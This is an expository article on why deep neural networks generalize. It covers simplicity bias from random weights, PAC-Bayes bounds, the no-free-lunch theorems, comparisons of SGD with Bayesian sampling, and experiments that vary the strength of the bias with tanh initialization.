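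Satisfying the bound also doesn't prove that a map is biased, since a map that gives every output the same probability satisfies it. And a map can be strongly biased without favouring simplicity. Dingle and colleagues filled a 32 by 32 matrix with random entries of +1 and −1, multiplied it by strings of 32 bits, and turned each number in the result into a 0 or a 1 depending on its sign. This is what a layer of a simple neural network does. More than half of the inputs produced fewer than 0.1% of the outputs, but an output's probability was unrelated to its complexity. The matrix's 1,024 random entries make the map complex and determine which outputs are common. When they instead built matrices by shifting a single row along by one place at a time, simplicity bias appeared only if that row was simple.

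The matrix is a fixed part of this map, and the data vary. In the parameter–function map, the weights vary, so they add nothing to the map's complexity. The theory therefore predicts simple functions from random weights, but it makes no such prediction about the outputs of one network with fixed random weights.

### Random networks on Boolean functions

Valle Pérez and colleagues tested the prediction on a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units, and one binary output. The units were ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. There are 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, possible functions from seven bits to one, and the researchers checked that the network can express almost all of them. They sampled up to ten billion random settings of the parameters and counted how often each function appeared.

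The frequencies followed Zipf's law, in which probability is inversely proportional to rank:

P(r) = 1 / (r·ln N),

where r is a function's rank from most to least common and N is the total number of functions. Since ln N is about 89, the formula gives the most common function about 1.1% of all draws. A uniform choice would give it one draw in 3 × 10^38. The formula fitted the measured frequencies without any adjustable constants. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated from it that probabilities range over 39 orders of magnitude, but ten billion draws can measure only about ten of these, so the rest is extrapolation.

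They then compared each function's probability with its Lempel–Ziv complexity in a sample of 100 million draws. To calculate the complexity, they counted the pieces found when reading the string forwards and backwards, averaged the two counts, and multiplied by log₂128 = 7. Every high-probability function had low complexity. The pattern also held for other complexity measures, including the size of the function's shortest Boolean expression and how often changing one or two input bits changes the output.

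A network that merely favoured outputs with mostly zeros or mostly ones would produce some of this pattern, because such strings compress well. Valle Pérez and colleagues therefore trained a similar network on target functions with equal numbers of zeros and ones. Its error still varied widely and rose with the complexity of the target, so the bias must involve more than an uneven balance of outputs. The networks did no better than guessing on truly random targets, but they did better on some targets that randomly drawn networks had generated, even though these had the highest possible Lempel–Ziv score. Lempel–Ziv complexity evidently does not capture some of the regularities that networks favour.

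### Random networks on images

For images, Valle Pérez and colleagues looked only at the labels a network gives to a fixed set of pictures. With two classes, even 1,000 pictures have 2^1,000 possible labellings, so no labelling would come up twice in a random sample, and counting how often each one appears would not show which are more likely.

They estimated the probabilities with a Gaussian process instead. When an infinitely wide network has random weights, its outputs on any set of inputs follow a joint bell-curve distribution, and the architecture determines how strongly the outputs for two inputs correlate. They could therefore calculate the probability of a labelling without sampling any networks. To check that this works for networks of ordinary width, they took ten MNIST images, drew ten million random networks with two hidden layers of 784 units, and counted how often each labelling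 appeared. The frequencies agreed closely with the Gaussian process estimates.

They then took 1,000 CIFAR10 images and drew 250 random parameter settings of a four-layer convolutional network. They measured complexity by the critical sample ratio, the share of images that have another input close by with a different label. Labellings with a higher ratio had much lower probability. This ratio measures smoothness, so the result shows that random image networks favour functions whose output rarely changes between nearby inputs, but it doesn't directly show that these functions have short descriptions.

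A theorem from PAC-Bayes theory, a branch of learning theory that gives guarantees relative to a prior, connects these probabilities with generalization. Let P(U) be the probability that a randomly drawn network labels all m training examples correctly. Suppose that a learner picks among the functions that fit the training set in proportion to their prior probability. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set, its expected error ε satisfies

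−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1).

If the prior gave every labelling the same probability, P(U) would be 2^(−m). For 10,000 training examples, the theorem would then guarantee only an error below about 50%, which is what guessing achieves. The guarantee improves if the prior gives more weight to the data's actual labels. Valle Pérez and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 images from each of three datasets, with the ten classes merged into two.

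| Dataset | Network | Measured error | Guaranteed maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Convolutional | 2.3% | 13.4% |
| MNIST | Fully connected | 3.1% | 16.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Convolutional | 7.1% | 17.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Fully connected | 7.0% | 18.8% |
| CIFAR10 | Convolutional | 32.0% | 48.5% |
| CIFAR10 | Fully connected | 34.1% | 51.8% |

The guarantees are loose, and for CIFAR10 they are at best barely better than guessing. But they rank the datasets in roughly the right order of difficulty. As the researchers randomized more of the labels, P(U) fell by many orders of magnitude, so the guaranteed maximum error rose along with the measured error. Unlike the capacity measures that failed in the random-label experiment, P(U) depends on the labels as well as on the network.

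### Does the bias survive training?

The theorem assumes that training picks functions in the way that random sampling does. Under random sampling, the probability of a function f that fits a training set S is

P_B(f|S) = P(f) / P(S),

where P(S) is the total prior probability of all functions that fit S. The alternative is to train the network many times from different random starting weights and record how often it arrives at f. If the two sets of probabilities match, the preference for certain functions was already present before training.

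Valle Pérez and colleagues made a first comparison by training the small Boolean network on 118 of the 128 possible inputs, which leaves 2^10 = 1,024 functions that fit. The frequency with which training found each function agreed closely with its Gaussian process estimate, with some scatter. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent often failed to fit the data, so they used Adam, a popular variant, and another variant that concentrates on the examples the network gets wrong.

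Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, ran the comparison on a much larger scale. In their main experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units each to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones. They did a million training runs on the same 10,000 images, stopped each run when the network classified every training image correctly, and recorded its labels for 100 test images. They also drew a million samples from the corresponding Gaussian process, conditioned on the same training data.

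There are 2^100, or about 10^30, ways to label 100 images, so the average labelling has a probability of 10^−30. Yet the same few tens of labellings made up 90% of the probability under both methods, which typically agreed on their probabilities to within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for the trained networks and 1.61% for random sampling. Only about one in 10^25 possible labellings has three errors or fewer, so random sampling must heavily favour accurate labellings to reach such a low error.

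Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement for other tasks and networks, such as convolutional networks trained on clothing images and a recurrent network trained on film reviews, which it reads one word at a time. Four variants of stochastic gradient descent also gave similar results. The researchers conclude that the bias comes mainly from the parameter–function map and that the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, plays a secondary role.

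They suggest an explanation based on volume. Each function that fits the data occupies a region of parameter space. If some regions are many orders of magnitude larger than others, a search that starts at a random point will most likely end in a large one, whatever route it takes. They point to a parallel in biology, where the RNA shapes found in nature tend to be those that random sequences produce most often, even though evolution is very different from random sampling.

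Other research also suggests that the choice of optimizer matters little. Valle Pérez and colleagues cite several experiments in which gradient descent on the whole training set did at most a few percentage points worse than the stochastic version. They also cite Felipe Petroski Such and colleagues, who trained deep networks without gradients, using genetic algorithms. Those networks learned by trial and error to do tasks such as playing games, so they are only indirect evidence about classifying images.

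### Where training departs from random sampling

Most of the agreement comes from tasks with clean labels on which the networks make few errors. When Mingard and colleagues randomized 20% of the MNIST training labels, the trained networks had an average error of 13.4% on 50 test images, compared with 5.8% for random sampling. The functions that both methods found had 99.3% of the probability under random sampling, but only 24.3% of training runs ended with one of them. Mingard and colleagues attribute this difference to a weaker bias. A function that fits random labels has to be complex, so the regions of parameter space that produce such functions differ less in size, and details of the optimizer have more influence on where training ends.

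Optimizer settings have smaller effects on clean data. A network trained on MNIST with Adam had an average error of 1.13% when each step used 32 examples and 2.67% when each step used 512. Making the steps four times as large reduced the second figure to 2.14%. These differences are small compared with the gap between a trained network's error and the 50% error of guessing, but an engineer would care about an error that more than doubles. The experiments support the claim that the parameter–function map explains why networks generalize at all, but give much less support to the claim that it explains why one trained network does better than another.

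The comparison also depends on the variance assumed for the random weights. Valle Pérez and colleagues got much weaker agreement on Boolean functions when they gave the Gaussian process a smaller weight variance. On images, they found that the weights of trained networks had about a tenth of the variance they had assumed, and using the measured variance raised every guaranteed error above 50%. They say stochastic gradient descent may have an additional bias towards good solutions.

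The random samples in these experiments also came from a Gaussian process rather than from actual finite-width networks. Mingard and colleagues note that Wenzel and colleagues (2020) found larger differences between training and sampling when they approximated finite networks directly. A Gaussian process is a kind of kernel method, and kernel methods do well on MNIST, so the substitution matters little there. But the close agreement between training and sampling probably doesn't extend to tasks like the random hierarchy model, where lazy networks did much worse.

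### Which design choices change the bias

If the bias comes from the parameter–function map, changing the architecture should change it. Valle Pérez and colleagues varied the number of hidden layers in their Boolean network from zero to eight. Going from no hidden layers to two made complex functions more common, probably because a network without hidden layers can't express most of them. Beyond two layers, the range of functions the network could express hardly changed, and extra layers shifted the probability towards simpler functions.

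The spread of the random weights had very little effect on the probabilities of Boolean functions in these experiments, but all of those networks used ReLUs. The spread can matter much more with other activation functions, the non-linear functions that units apply. In networks that use the S-shaped function tanh, larger initial weights weaken the bias towards simple functions. Mingard, Rees and colleagues used this effect to vary the bias in their 2025 experiments.

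Mingard and colleagues studied max-pooling, in which a convolutional network keeps only the strongest response in each small patch of an image, making its output less sensitive to small shifts. Adding max-pooling reduced the average error on clothing images from 2.25% to 1.96%. It also raised the probability of the most accurate labelling they found, both in trained networks and under random sampling, so the change improved the network's bias before training began. This supports the view that engineers encode knowledge about images in the architecture, since a preference for functions that tolerate small shifts suits photographs but has no obvious connection with short descriptions in general.

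### Deep learning as program synthesis

Zach Furman's essay *Deep learning as program synthesis* (2026) makes a stronger claim, though he presents it as a working hypothesis rather than finished research. He proposes that training searches for a simple program that explains the data, where a program is a computation built from small steps that each use only a few inputs. The ideal version of this search is Solomonoff induction, which gives shorter programs more weight and discards those that don't fit the data. Solomonoff induction is impossible to compute, but Furman suggests that deep learning does something similar with a feasible amount of computation.

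His evidence comes mainly from researchers who have worked out how particular networks compute their answers. In one experiment, a small network was trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113, using about 30% of the possible pairs. It quickly memorized those pairs but did no better than chance on the rest. After much more training, its accuracy on the other pairs suddenly jumped to nearly 100%. By then, it had developed a method for addition that represented each number as an angle on a circle and combined the angles using trigonometry. The memorized answers and the trigonometric method fitted the training data about equally well, so something other than the data led the network to switch. Here it was weight decay, a penalty on large weights, so the experiment doesn't show that a network would switch without it.

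Furman also cites work on InceptionV1, an image classifier in which a unit that responds to dogs' heads takes its input from units that respond to eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. He accepts that researchers understand only a few networks this clearly. He argues that the rest may run programs in a form that current methods can't read, just as someone measuring the voltages of single transistors in a computer would struggle to discover what game it was running. This may be true, but it makes his hypothesis harder to test, because failing to find programs in most networks doesn't count against it. He also acknowledges that nobody has yet defined precisely what it means for a network with continuous weights to contain a program.

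Two settings of a network's parameters can compute the same function and still respond differently to further training, because their gradients differ. The prior P(f) adds up the probabilities of all the settings that compute f, so it doesn't capture these differences.

In his replies to readers, Furman estimates that random sampling may be about 80% of the explanation. The clearest exceptions are pseudorandom functions, which follow a short rule but look random to any efficient test. A large enough network can encode such a rule in its weights, so random sampling gives these functions some probability. If the training labels came from one of them, sampling conditioned on enough data would eventually find it. Stochastic gradient descent almost never would, because any method that could learn these functions in a reasonable amount of time would also break modern cryptography. Parity is another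 example, since gradient-based methods also learn it very slowly. What a network learns early in training can also affect what it can learn later, and random sampling has no equivalent of this.

These exceptions matter only when gradient descent can't reach the target function, and the MNIST results suggest that it can reach the function that labels handwritten digits.

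## Could either explanation work without the other?

A preference for simple functions helps a learner only if the functions it has to learn are simple. The no-free-lunch theorems of the 1990s make this point exact. Schaffer (1994), in *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance*, proved that whatever a learner gains over guessing in some situations, it loses in others. David Wolpert published the best-known version in 1996. For tasks with two labels, it implies that if all possible relationships between inputs and labels are equally likely, every learner has an expected error of exactly one half on inputs outside its training set (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021, *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*).

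### A count with three bits

For example, a function of three bits assigns a 0 or a 1 to each of eight inputs, so there are 2^8 = 256 such functions. Suppose the target outputs the first bit, and the training set contains the inputs 000, 011, 100 and 111, with labels 0, 0, 1 and 1. The learner has to predict the labels of 001, 010, 101 and 110. There are 2^4 = 16 ways to label these four inputs, and all 16 resulting functions fit the training data.

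One learner notices that each training label equals the first bit and predicts 0, 0, 1 and 1. We can compare these predictions with all 16 completions:

| Correct predictions (out of 4) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of completions | 1 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1 |

That makes 32 correct predictions out of 64. The total doesn't depend on what the learner predicts, because each unseen input has the label 0 in eight completions and the label 1 in the other eight. A learner that always predicted the opposite of the first bit would produce the same table. The counts also illustrate Schaffer's law, since the learner beats guessing on five completions and does worse than guessing on another five. The total is the same for every other labelling of the four training inputs, so the average accuracy on unseen inputs over all 256 functions is also one half. Louis writes in his commentary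 for the University of Oxford that deep networks, too, do no better than guessing when averaged over all Boolean functions.

The error of one half applies only to unseen inputs. Over all eight inputs, a learner that remembers its training labels makes two mistakes on average, an error of one quarter. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook version of the theorem, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald also describe, counts errors on seen and unseen inputs together. For any learner that sees at most half of the inputs, there is a task on which its expected error is at least a quarter and another learner makes no mistakes.

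The learner that copies the first bit gets all four predictions right if the target is the first bit. If the target is parity, which outputs 1 when an odd number of the bits are 1, it gets all four wrong, because parity matches the first bit on the four training inputs and differs from it on the other four. The learner has the same bias and training data in both cases, so its bias can't explain its success without some fact about which targets occur. That fact can't just be that the target has a short description, because parity has one too.

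### A regular world and an unbiased learner

If the target is still the first bit but the learner picks uniformly among the 16 functions that fit, the predictions vary instead of the target. The table stays the same, with one pick in 16 getting all four labels right and a pick getting two right on average. A lookup table that stores the training labels and tosses a coin for any other input is the same learner, since four coin tosses also produce each completion with probability 1/16. The target is very regular, but neither learner gives the regular completion more weight than the others.

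One formula covers both halves of the argument. For an unseen input, let p be the probability that its true label is 1, given the training data, and let q be the probability that the learner predicts 1. The learner sees only the training data, so its prediction is correct with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = ½ + 2(p − ½)(q − ½).

If all targets are equally likely, the learner is right about unseen inputs half the time, whatever its bias. If the learner has no bias, it is also right half the time, however regular the world is. The learner does worse than guessing if it favours the less likely label, which can happen when it expects the label to match the input's first bit but the label is actually the parity of the bits. So to do better than chance, the world and the learner must both favour some answers over others, and they must favour the same ones.

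### Is the average over all targets meaningful?

The conclusion that all learners are equally good depends on weighting every target equally. Rao and colleagues (1995), in *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*, accept Schaffer's law but argue that it is relevant only in a uniformly random universe, because it ignores how likely each target is. In the three-bit example, equal weights mean that knowing the labels of four inputs doesn't help predict the other four. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz, whom Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite, points out that a uniform distribution over infinite sequences of 0s and 1s gives a total probability of zero to the sequences a computer program could produce. Starting from equal weights is therefore not neutral, because it means being certain in advance that the world has no pattern to learn.

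Wolpert had considered this objection. He accepted that some algorithms do better than others in practice and attributed this to a non-uniform distribution of targets, but he asked what could justify assuming such a distribution. He also found that, among possible distributions over targets, as many favour learner A over learner B as the reverse. He concluded that anyone who uses a learning algorithm has to show that the true distribution suits it.

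Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that counting distributions equally needs justifying just as much as counting targets equally does. They also doubt that it makes sense to assign an objective probability to every possible learning situation. In their view, Wolpert has to defend his uniform distribution and hasn't.

They do accept a weaker theorem that needs no averaging. For any learner that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other learner does well. This is enough to show that a bias can't explain success by itself. Wolpert drew a similar conclusion from his own proof in *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error*. Since pure reasoning can't show that fitting the training data leads to good predictions elsewhere, anyone who trains a network relies on an assumption about the physical universe.

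### One broad bias for many tasks

*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) argues that a single preference for simplicity can serve many domains, because real datasets are highly compressible, whereas nearly all uniformly drawn datasets are incompressible. The paper therefore rejects the common view that the no-free-lunch theorems imply that every problem needs its own specialized learner.

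Their evidence that real labels are compressible comes from using trained networks to compress them. To send someone the labels of inputs they already have, you can send a classifier, then a short code for each label it predicts correctly and a longer code for each one it gets wrong. A million yes-or-no labels take a million bits to list. With a classifier that is right 90% of the time and always gives its predictions a confidence of 90%, the codes take about 469,000 bits, so the method saves space if the classifier itself takes less than about 531,000 bits.

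For CIFAR10, a plain list of the 50,000 training labels takes about 166,000 bits. Storing a network with a million parameters in full takes far more, so Goldblum and colleagues first compressed the network. The compressed network, the codes for the labels and the decompression software together took less space than the list. The same was true for most of the tabular datasets they tested. For uniformly random labels, the probability of saving even 100 bits is below 2^(−99).

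Goldblum and colleagues use this reasoning to prove a no-free-lunch theorem. If the labels are random, then with high probability no classifier with a description much shorter than the list of labels can do appreciably better than guessing, even on the examples used to choose it. This is consistent with the random-label experiment, where the networks that memorized CIFAR10 had over a million parameters, enough to store all the labels.

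To show how broad the networks' preference is, Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on web pages, and turned each row into an image with one pixel per column of the table. Neighbouring pixels had no special relationship, so the built-in assumptions of a convolutional network were wrong for these images. Small convolutional networks nevertheless performed well. The researchers then calculated how much error a theorem allows for a network h with a short description. With probability at least 1 − δ,

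error on new examples ≤ training error + √[(K(h)·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n],

where n is the number of training examples and K(h) is the length in bits of a self-contained description of h. For a network that compresses to 2,000 bits and has 100,000 examples, the last term is about 8 percentage points at 99% confidence. The guaranteed errors nearly matched the measured ones, and the paper concludes that a preference for simple functions accounts for almost all of the networks' success on these tables.

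This conclusion overstates the network's role. The guarantee is strong only if a network with a short description also has a low training error, and that depends on the labels. Sterkenburg and colleagues make this objection to compression bounds in general, arguing that the bounds are tight only when the functions that fit the data are compressible under the chosen code, which is an assumption about the task.

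Goldblum and colleagues also tested language models, which predict the next item in a sequence. They generated number sequences from short formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave exponentially lower probability to sequences that needed longer formulas, and its larger versions gave simple sequences more probability than its smaller ones did. GPT-3 could have learned this preference from its training text. But randomly initialized copies of GPT-2, an earlier model, had no training, and they also produced repetitive ten-bit strings far more often than irregular ones. Averaged over all ten-bit strings, any method for guessing the next bit is right exactly half the time. The untrained networks did better than that on simple strings, so they must have done worse on complex ones.

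### Preferences instead of restrictions

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) calls this kind of preference a soft inductive bias. A restriction bias excludes some functions, as when a statistician allows only straight lines. A learner with a soft bias can represent a huge range of functions but favours the simpler ones among those that fit the data. Wilson argues that this combination explains why overparameterized models generalize, and that this behaviour isn't specific to neural networks, since he reproduces it with simple linear models. He still considers deep learning distinctive in other ways, including its ability to learn its own internal features and its relative universality.

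Goldblum and colleagues showed how a soft bias works by fitting a high-degree polynomial with a penalty on each coefficient that grew with the square of its term's degree. The learner did at least as well as a low-degree polynomial when data were scarce, because the penalty dominated, and at least as well as an unpenalized high-degree polynomial when data were plentiful, because the data outweighed the penalty. They got a similar result by averaging the outputs of two image classifiers, GoogLeNet, which does better on small datasets, and a larger vision transformer, which does better on ImageNet. A penalty on the transformer's share of the average made the combination use GoogLeNet unless the data favoured the transformer, and the combination did well on both kinds of dataset.

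These results show that one learner can handle many tasks without an engineer choosing a model for each, but not that it could do so without a suitable world. The polynomial learner is built on the assumption that low-degree terms usually matter most, so it would be at a disadvantage on a target made of high-degree terms. Goldblum's and Wilson's arguments both depend on real targets being simple in the sense that their learners favor.

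### Guarantees relative to a chosen bias

Learning theory shows that some procedures are better than others, which seems to conflict with the no-free-lunch theorems. Cross-validation, for instance, tests candidate models on examples held out from training and keeps the best. According to Wolpert's result, it has no more justification than anti-cross-validation, which keeps the worst. Sterkenburg and Grünwald resolve the conflict by distinguishing two kinds of algorithm. The theorems concern algorithms that take only data as input, so their bias is built in. Many standard algorithms also take a model class as input, and the user expresses a bias by choosing it.

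Statistical learning theory guarantees results for training-error minimization and cross-validation only relative to the models they choose from. If a class of functions has a finite VC dimension and there are enough examples, the function with the fewest training errors will probably be nearly as good as the best in the class, whatever the source of the data. For cross-validation, Goldblum and colleagues calculate that if you choose among 100 million models using 20,000 held-out examples, the chosen model's error on new data will almost certainly be within 3.4 percentage points of its measured error. Anti-cross-validation, which chooses the model with the most held-out errors, has no comparable advantage. But if all 100 million models are bad, cross-validation will still choose a bad one. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) concludes that a learning algorithm can be justified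 relative to a model class even though the choice of class can't be justified absolutely.

This reply is less useful for neural networks. The classical guarantee holds whether or not the chosen class suits the task, but it doesn't cover networks that can fit random labels. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that explaining these networks' success therefore depends directly on their having a good bias.

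### Are the explanations rivals?

Philosophers of science describe many why-questions as contrastive. They ask why one thing happened rather than another, and a good answer cites a difference between the two cases. Suppose a gardener's tomatoes ripen. If we ask why they ripened when the neighbour's tomatoes of the same variety did not, the answer might be that the gardener's plot gets more sun. If we ask why they ripened when the figs beside them did not, the answer has to cite a difference between tomatoes and figs, since both plants had the sun. Both answers can be true because they answer different questions.

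The two explanations often answer different questions. A network trained on photographs with true labels predicts well on new photographs, but the same network trained on those photographs with random labels does not. The network is the same in both cases, so the data must explain the difference. A lookup table built from the correctly labeled photographs also predicts poorly on new ones, and here the learner must explain the difference, because the data are the same. Chollet's claim that generalization has little to do with the models themselves is a reasonable explanation of the first difference but a poor explanation of the second.

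Both kinds of question can apply to the same network. In the modular-addition experiment, the data can't explain why the network switched from memorized sums to trigonometry. But if the whole 113 by 113 addition table were filled with random numbers, the 30% of entries used for training would carry no information about the rest, and the network would get about one in 113 of the others right, however long it trained.

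Comparing two cases can show which factor made the difference between them, but there is no general way to divide a network's success between the factors. With p = q = 0.9, the formula for accuracy on an unseen input gives 82%, which is 32 points above guessing. Setting either p or q to ½ removes all 32 points, so crediting each factor with the accuracy lost in its absence would assign 64 points to a gain of 32. The gain is a product, like the area of a rectangle, so no particular part of it belongs to either factor.

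We can still calculate how much changing one factor would help from a given starting point. If p is 0.95 and q is 0.6, accuracy is 59%. Raising q to 0.7 increases it to 68%, while making the world perfectly predictable, with p = 1, increases it only to 60%. Here the learner limits performance. If the two values were swapped, the task would limit performance, and a better learner would barely improve accuracy.

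### How specific must the shared bias be?

Furman took a similar position in the comments under his essay *Deep learning as program synthesis*. A reader, Artemy, had said that a claim about generalization must ultimately be a claim about the learned function. Furman replied that generalization is a property of the whole learning setup, not of a function in isolation. He said that the learner must prefer simple solutions and real-world tasks must tend to have them, and that neither condition is enough alone. Another commenter, Alex, agreed that the world and the network must share a specific bias, but added that what counts as simple depends on the language used to describe it. Furman accepted that the condition on real-world tasks still needs its own explanation.

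Artemy then raised a harder problem. A preference for short programs is supposed to work in every domain. If ordinary architectures have this preference from the start, the only remaining difficulty should be finding a function that fits the data. Yet architecture and data augmentation both affect how well networks generalize, which suggests that networks need some bias beyond algorithmic simplicity. He also suggested that the choice of description language may matter more when the dataset is small.

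Comments on a forum are not evidence, but the gap between the Inception network and the MLPs on CIFAR10 supports his doubt, because a preference for simple functions that both share can't explain the gap.

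## What happens when the data and the network's bias are varied separately?

The random-label experiment changed only the data. Researchers can hardly change a ReLU network's bias towards simple functions, and until they could weaken it, they couldn't rule out that some other property explained why networks generalize. In 2025, Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias by using tanh units instead of ReLUs, then varied both the bias and the complexity of the data.

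### How the experiment works

The task is again to learn a Boolean function of seven bits. The network has ten layers of 40 tanh units and can represent all 2^128 such functions. In each run, the researchers choose a target function and train the network on a random 64 of the 128 inputs until it labels all of them correctly. They then count its errors on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set.

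The strength of the bias depends on σ_w, the standard deviation of the bell curve from which the researchers draw the initial weights. When the weights are small, similar inputs stay similar as they pass through the layers. In the chaotic regime, where the weights are large, each layer magnifies small differences between inputs before tanh squashes the result into the range from −1 to 1, so even similar inputs produce unrelated activity after many layers. Mingard and colleagues showed that in the limit of infinite width, depth and weight size, the outputs for different inputs are independent, so every function has the same probability and the bias disappears.

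The complexity of the data depends on the target. Targets picked at random would almost never be simple. Drawing them from random networks would produce simple ones, but might also bring in other biases of the networks. The researchers instead took strings of 128 bits with a chosen number of ones, shuffled each kind a million times, and sorted the results by Lempel–Ziv complexity. Most of the simple targets found this way give the same output for nearly every input. So for some further experiments, the researchers repeated a short random string until it filled all 128 places, which gives simple functions with a more even mix of zeros and ones.

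### Errors on simple and complex targets

The main comparison is between three learners. The first is a network with σ_w = 1, whose prior resembles that of a ReLU network. The second is the same network with σ_w = 8, which has a weaker preference for simple functions. The third picks uniformly among all functions that fit the training set. The researchers trained each network 1,000 times on each target, starting from new random weights each time.

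The network with σ_w = 1 made far fewer errors than the one with σ_w = 8 on simple targets, but both did badly on very complex ones. The unbiased learner did no better than guessing on any target. The two networks had the same size, training data and optimizer, so the difference in their errors must come from the initial weights.

With σ_w = 1, the function that training found most often was typically simpler than the target, while with σ_w = 8 training typically ended at functions more complex than the target. The gap between the two networks' errors shrank as the target became more complex, because a preference for simple functions helps little when the target isn't simple.

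The no-free-lunch theorems imply that because the strongly biased network does better than guessing on simple targets, it must do worse than guessing on others. The difference can be almost too small to notice on any one of them. About half of all functions have the highest possible complexity, so doing very slightly worse than guessing on each of these is enough to cancel a large advantage on the few simple ones.

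### Why a strong preference can still be too weak

The network with σ_w = 8 is still strongly biased towards simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that it gives the simplest functions about 10^25 times the average probability, which is 3 × 10^−39. The number of functions at each level of complexity explains why this isn't enough.

Each extra bit of complexity doubles the number of functions, so there are about 2^K functions of complexity K. Let P(K) be the probability that a network with random weights computes any function of complexity K, which is the sum of P(f) over all of them. Suppose that P(f) is proportional to 2^(−αK), where α measures the strength of the bias. Then

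P(K) ∝ 2^K · 2^(−αK) = 2^((1−α)K).

If α = 1, the two factors cancel, and a random network is equally likely to have any complexity. If α is less than 1, P(K) grows exponentially with K. The table compares functions of complexity 20 and 120 for several values of α.

| α | One simple function is more probable than one complex function by a factor of | Getting some complex function is more probable than getting some simple one by a factor of |
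|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^30 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10^27 | 1,000 |
| 0.65 | 4 × 10^19 | 3 × 10^10 |
| 0 | 1 | 10^30 |

These figures are calculated from the formula, not measured. If the formula held exactly over 128 bits, the estimate of 10^25 would imply a value of about 0.65. A network with that bias would be far more likely to produce any particular simple function than any particular complex one, but a random draw would still almost always be complex. Even a bias 10% weaker than the one that cancels the growth makes complex functions, as a group, a thousand times more likely than simple ones.

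Mingard and colleagues measured P(K) directly by drawing 100 million random settings of the weights. It was nearly flat with σ_w = 1 and heavily concentrated on complex functions with σ_w = 8. Of the many functions that fit a training set, the network with σ_w = 8 therefore usually ends up with a complex one, and gradient descent doesn't correct this, so the network overfits in the classical way.

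The paper's claim that the bias "exactly counteracts" the growth is stronger than this evidence supports. The 2023 preprint called the bias "strong enough to counteract" it. A nearly flat P(K) rules out a much weaker bias, but the slope also depends on how one measures complexity. The Lempel–Ziv measure exaggerates the complexity of the most complex strings, and the theory behind the bias gives only an upper bound on P(f), with constants that depend on the measure. An even stronger bias, with α above 1, should make complex functions hard to find, but Mingard and colleagues couldn't strengthen the bias much, so they have not tested this prediction.

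### Limiting complexity directly

Another way to favour simple functions is to forbid complex ones. Mingard and colleagues set a maximum complexity K_M and discarded every function above it. Training on 100 inputs left 28 unseen, so 2^28 (about 268 million) functions fit the training data, few enough for a computer to check them all.

When K_M was below the complexity of the target, the learners usually couldn't fit the training data. Their errors on new inputs were lowest when K_M was equal to the target's complexity. As K_M rose further, the unbiased learner's error grew in a straight line. A standard result in learning theory predicts this. If a learner picks a function that fits m examples from a set of |H| functions, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error is at most

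(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / m.

With a limit of K_M bits, |H| is about 2^K_M, so each extra bit raises the maximum error by ln 2/m, which is 0.7 percentage points for 100 examples. With 100 examples and 95% confidence, the guaranteed maximum is 31% for a limit of 40 bits and 45% for 60 bits.

The error of the network with σ_w = 1 hardly changed when the limit rose above the target's complexity, because the network almost never found the functions that the higher limit allowed. In 10,000 samples, it produced no functions with a complexity above about 70, while the network with σ_w = 8 produced none below about 70. The strongly biased network doesn't need the limit, but the unbiased learner does well only if someone sets the limit near the target's complexity, which nobody knows in advance for a real task.

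The bound depends on how many functions are in the set, not on how simple they are. An equally small set of very complex functions would give the same guarantee if one of them fit the data. Simplicity is a useful criterion in this experiment because the targets on which the network succeeds are simple.

### Predicting what training finds

If the network's bias and the structure of the data explain most of what happens, it should be possible to measure each separately and combine them to predict the results of training. The derivation starts from the formula for random sampling:

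1. A function f that fits the training set S has the probability P(f|S) = P(f)/P(S), and any other function has probability zero.
2. Let ε(f) be the fraction of all 128 inputs that f labels incorrectly. The probability that f gets one randomly chosen input right is 1 − ε(f), so the probability that it gets m of them right is (1 − ε(f))^m. Averaged over all training sets of size m, this is the probability that f fits.
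3. If P(S) doesn't vary much from one training set to another, we can replace it with its average. The average probability of f is then proportional to P(f)·(1 − ε(f))^m.
4. Adding up all functions of the same complexity K gives the approximation P(K|S) ∝ P(K)·(1 − ε(K))^m.

The fourth step is the roughest because there are far too many functions to add up. For each level of complexity, Mingard and colleagues averaged (1 − ε)^m over only the five functions with the fewest errors, then multiplied the average by P(K). Functions with more errors matter much less, because their weight falls exponentially with ε. To find the best five, they checked all of the roughly 276 million functions that differ from the target on at most five inputs, and sampled others that differ more. They assume, without proof, that this product is proportional to the full sum.

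The second step is also approximate, because the training inputs are all different and make up half of the 128 inputs. The formula gives a 7.8% chance that a function with five wrong labels fits a random training set of 64 inputs, but the true chance is 2.9%.

In the final formula, P(K) depends only on the network, and researchers can measure it without training data. The other factor depends only on the target and the size of the training set. Suppose the best functions of complexity 40 have an error of 2%, and the best functions of complexity 100 have an error of 10%. With 64 training examples, the data factor is 0.98^64 = 0.27 for the first group and 0.90^64 = 0.0012 for the second, so it favours the simpler functions by about 230 to one. If P(K) were flat, training would nearly always find one of the simpler functions. With α = 0.65, P(K) favours the more complex functions by 2^21, or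 about two million to one, so training would find one of them about 9,000 times as often as one of the simpler functions. The data would need about 171 examples to outweigh this bias, but the whole task has only 128 inputs.

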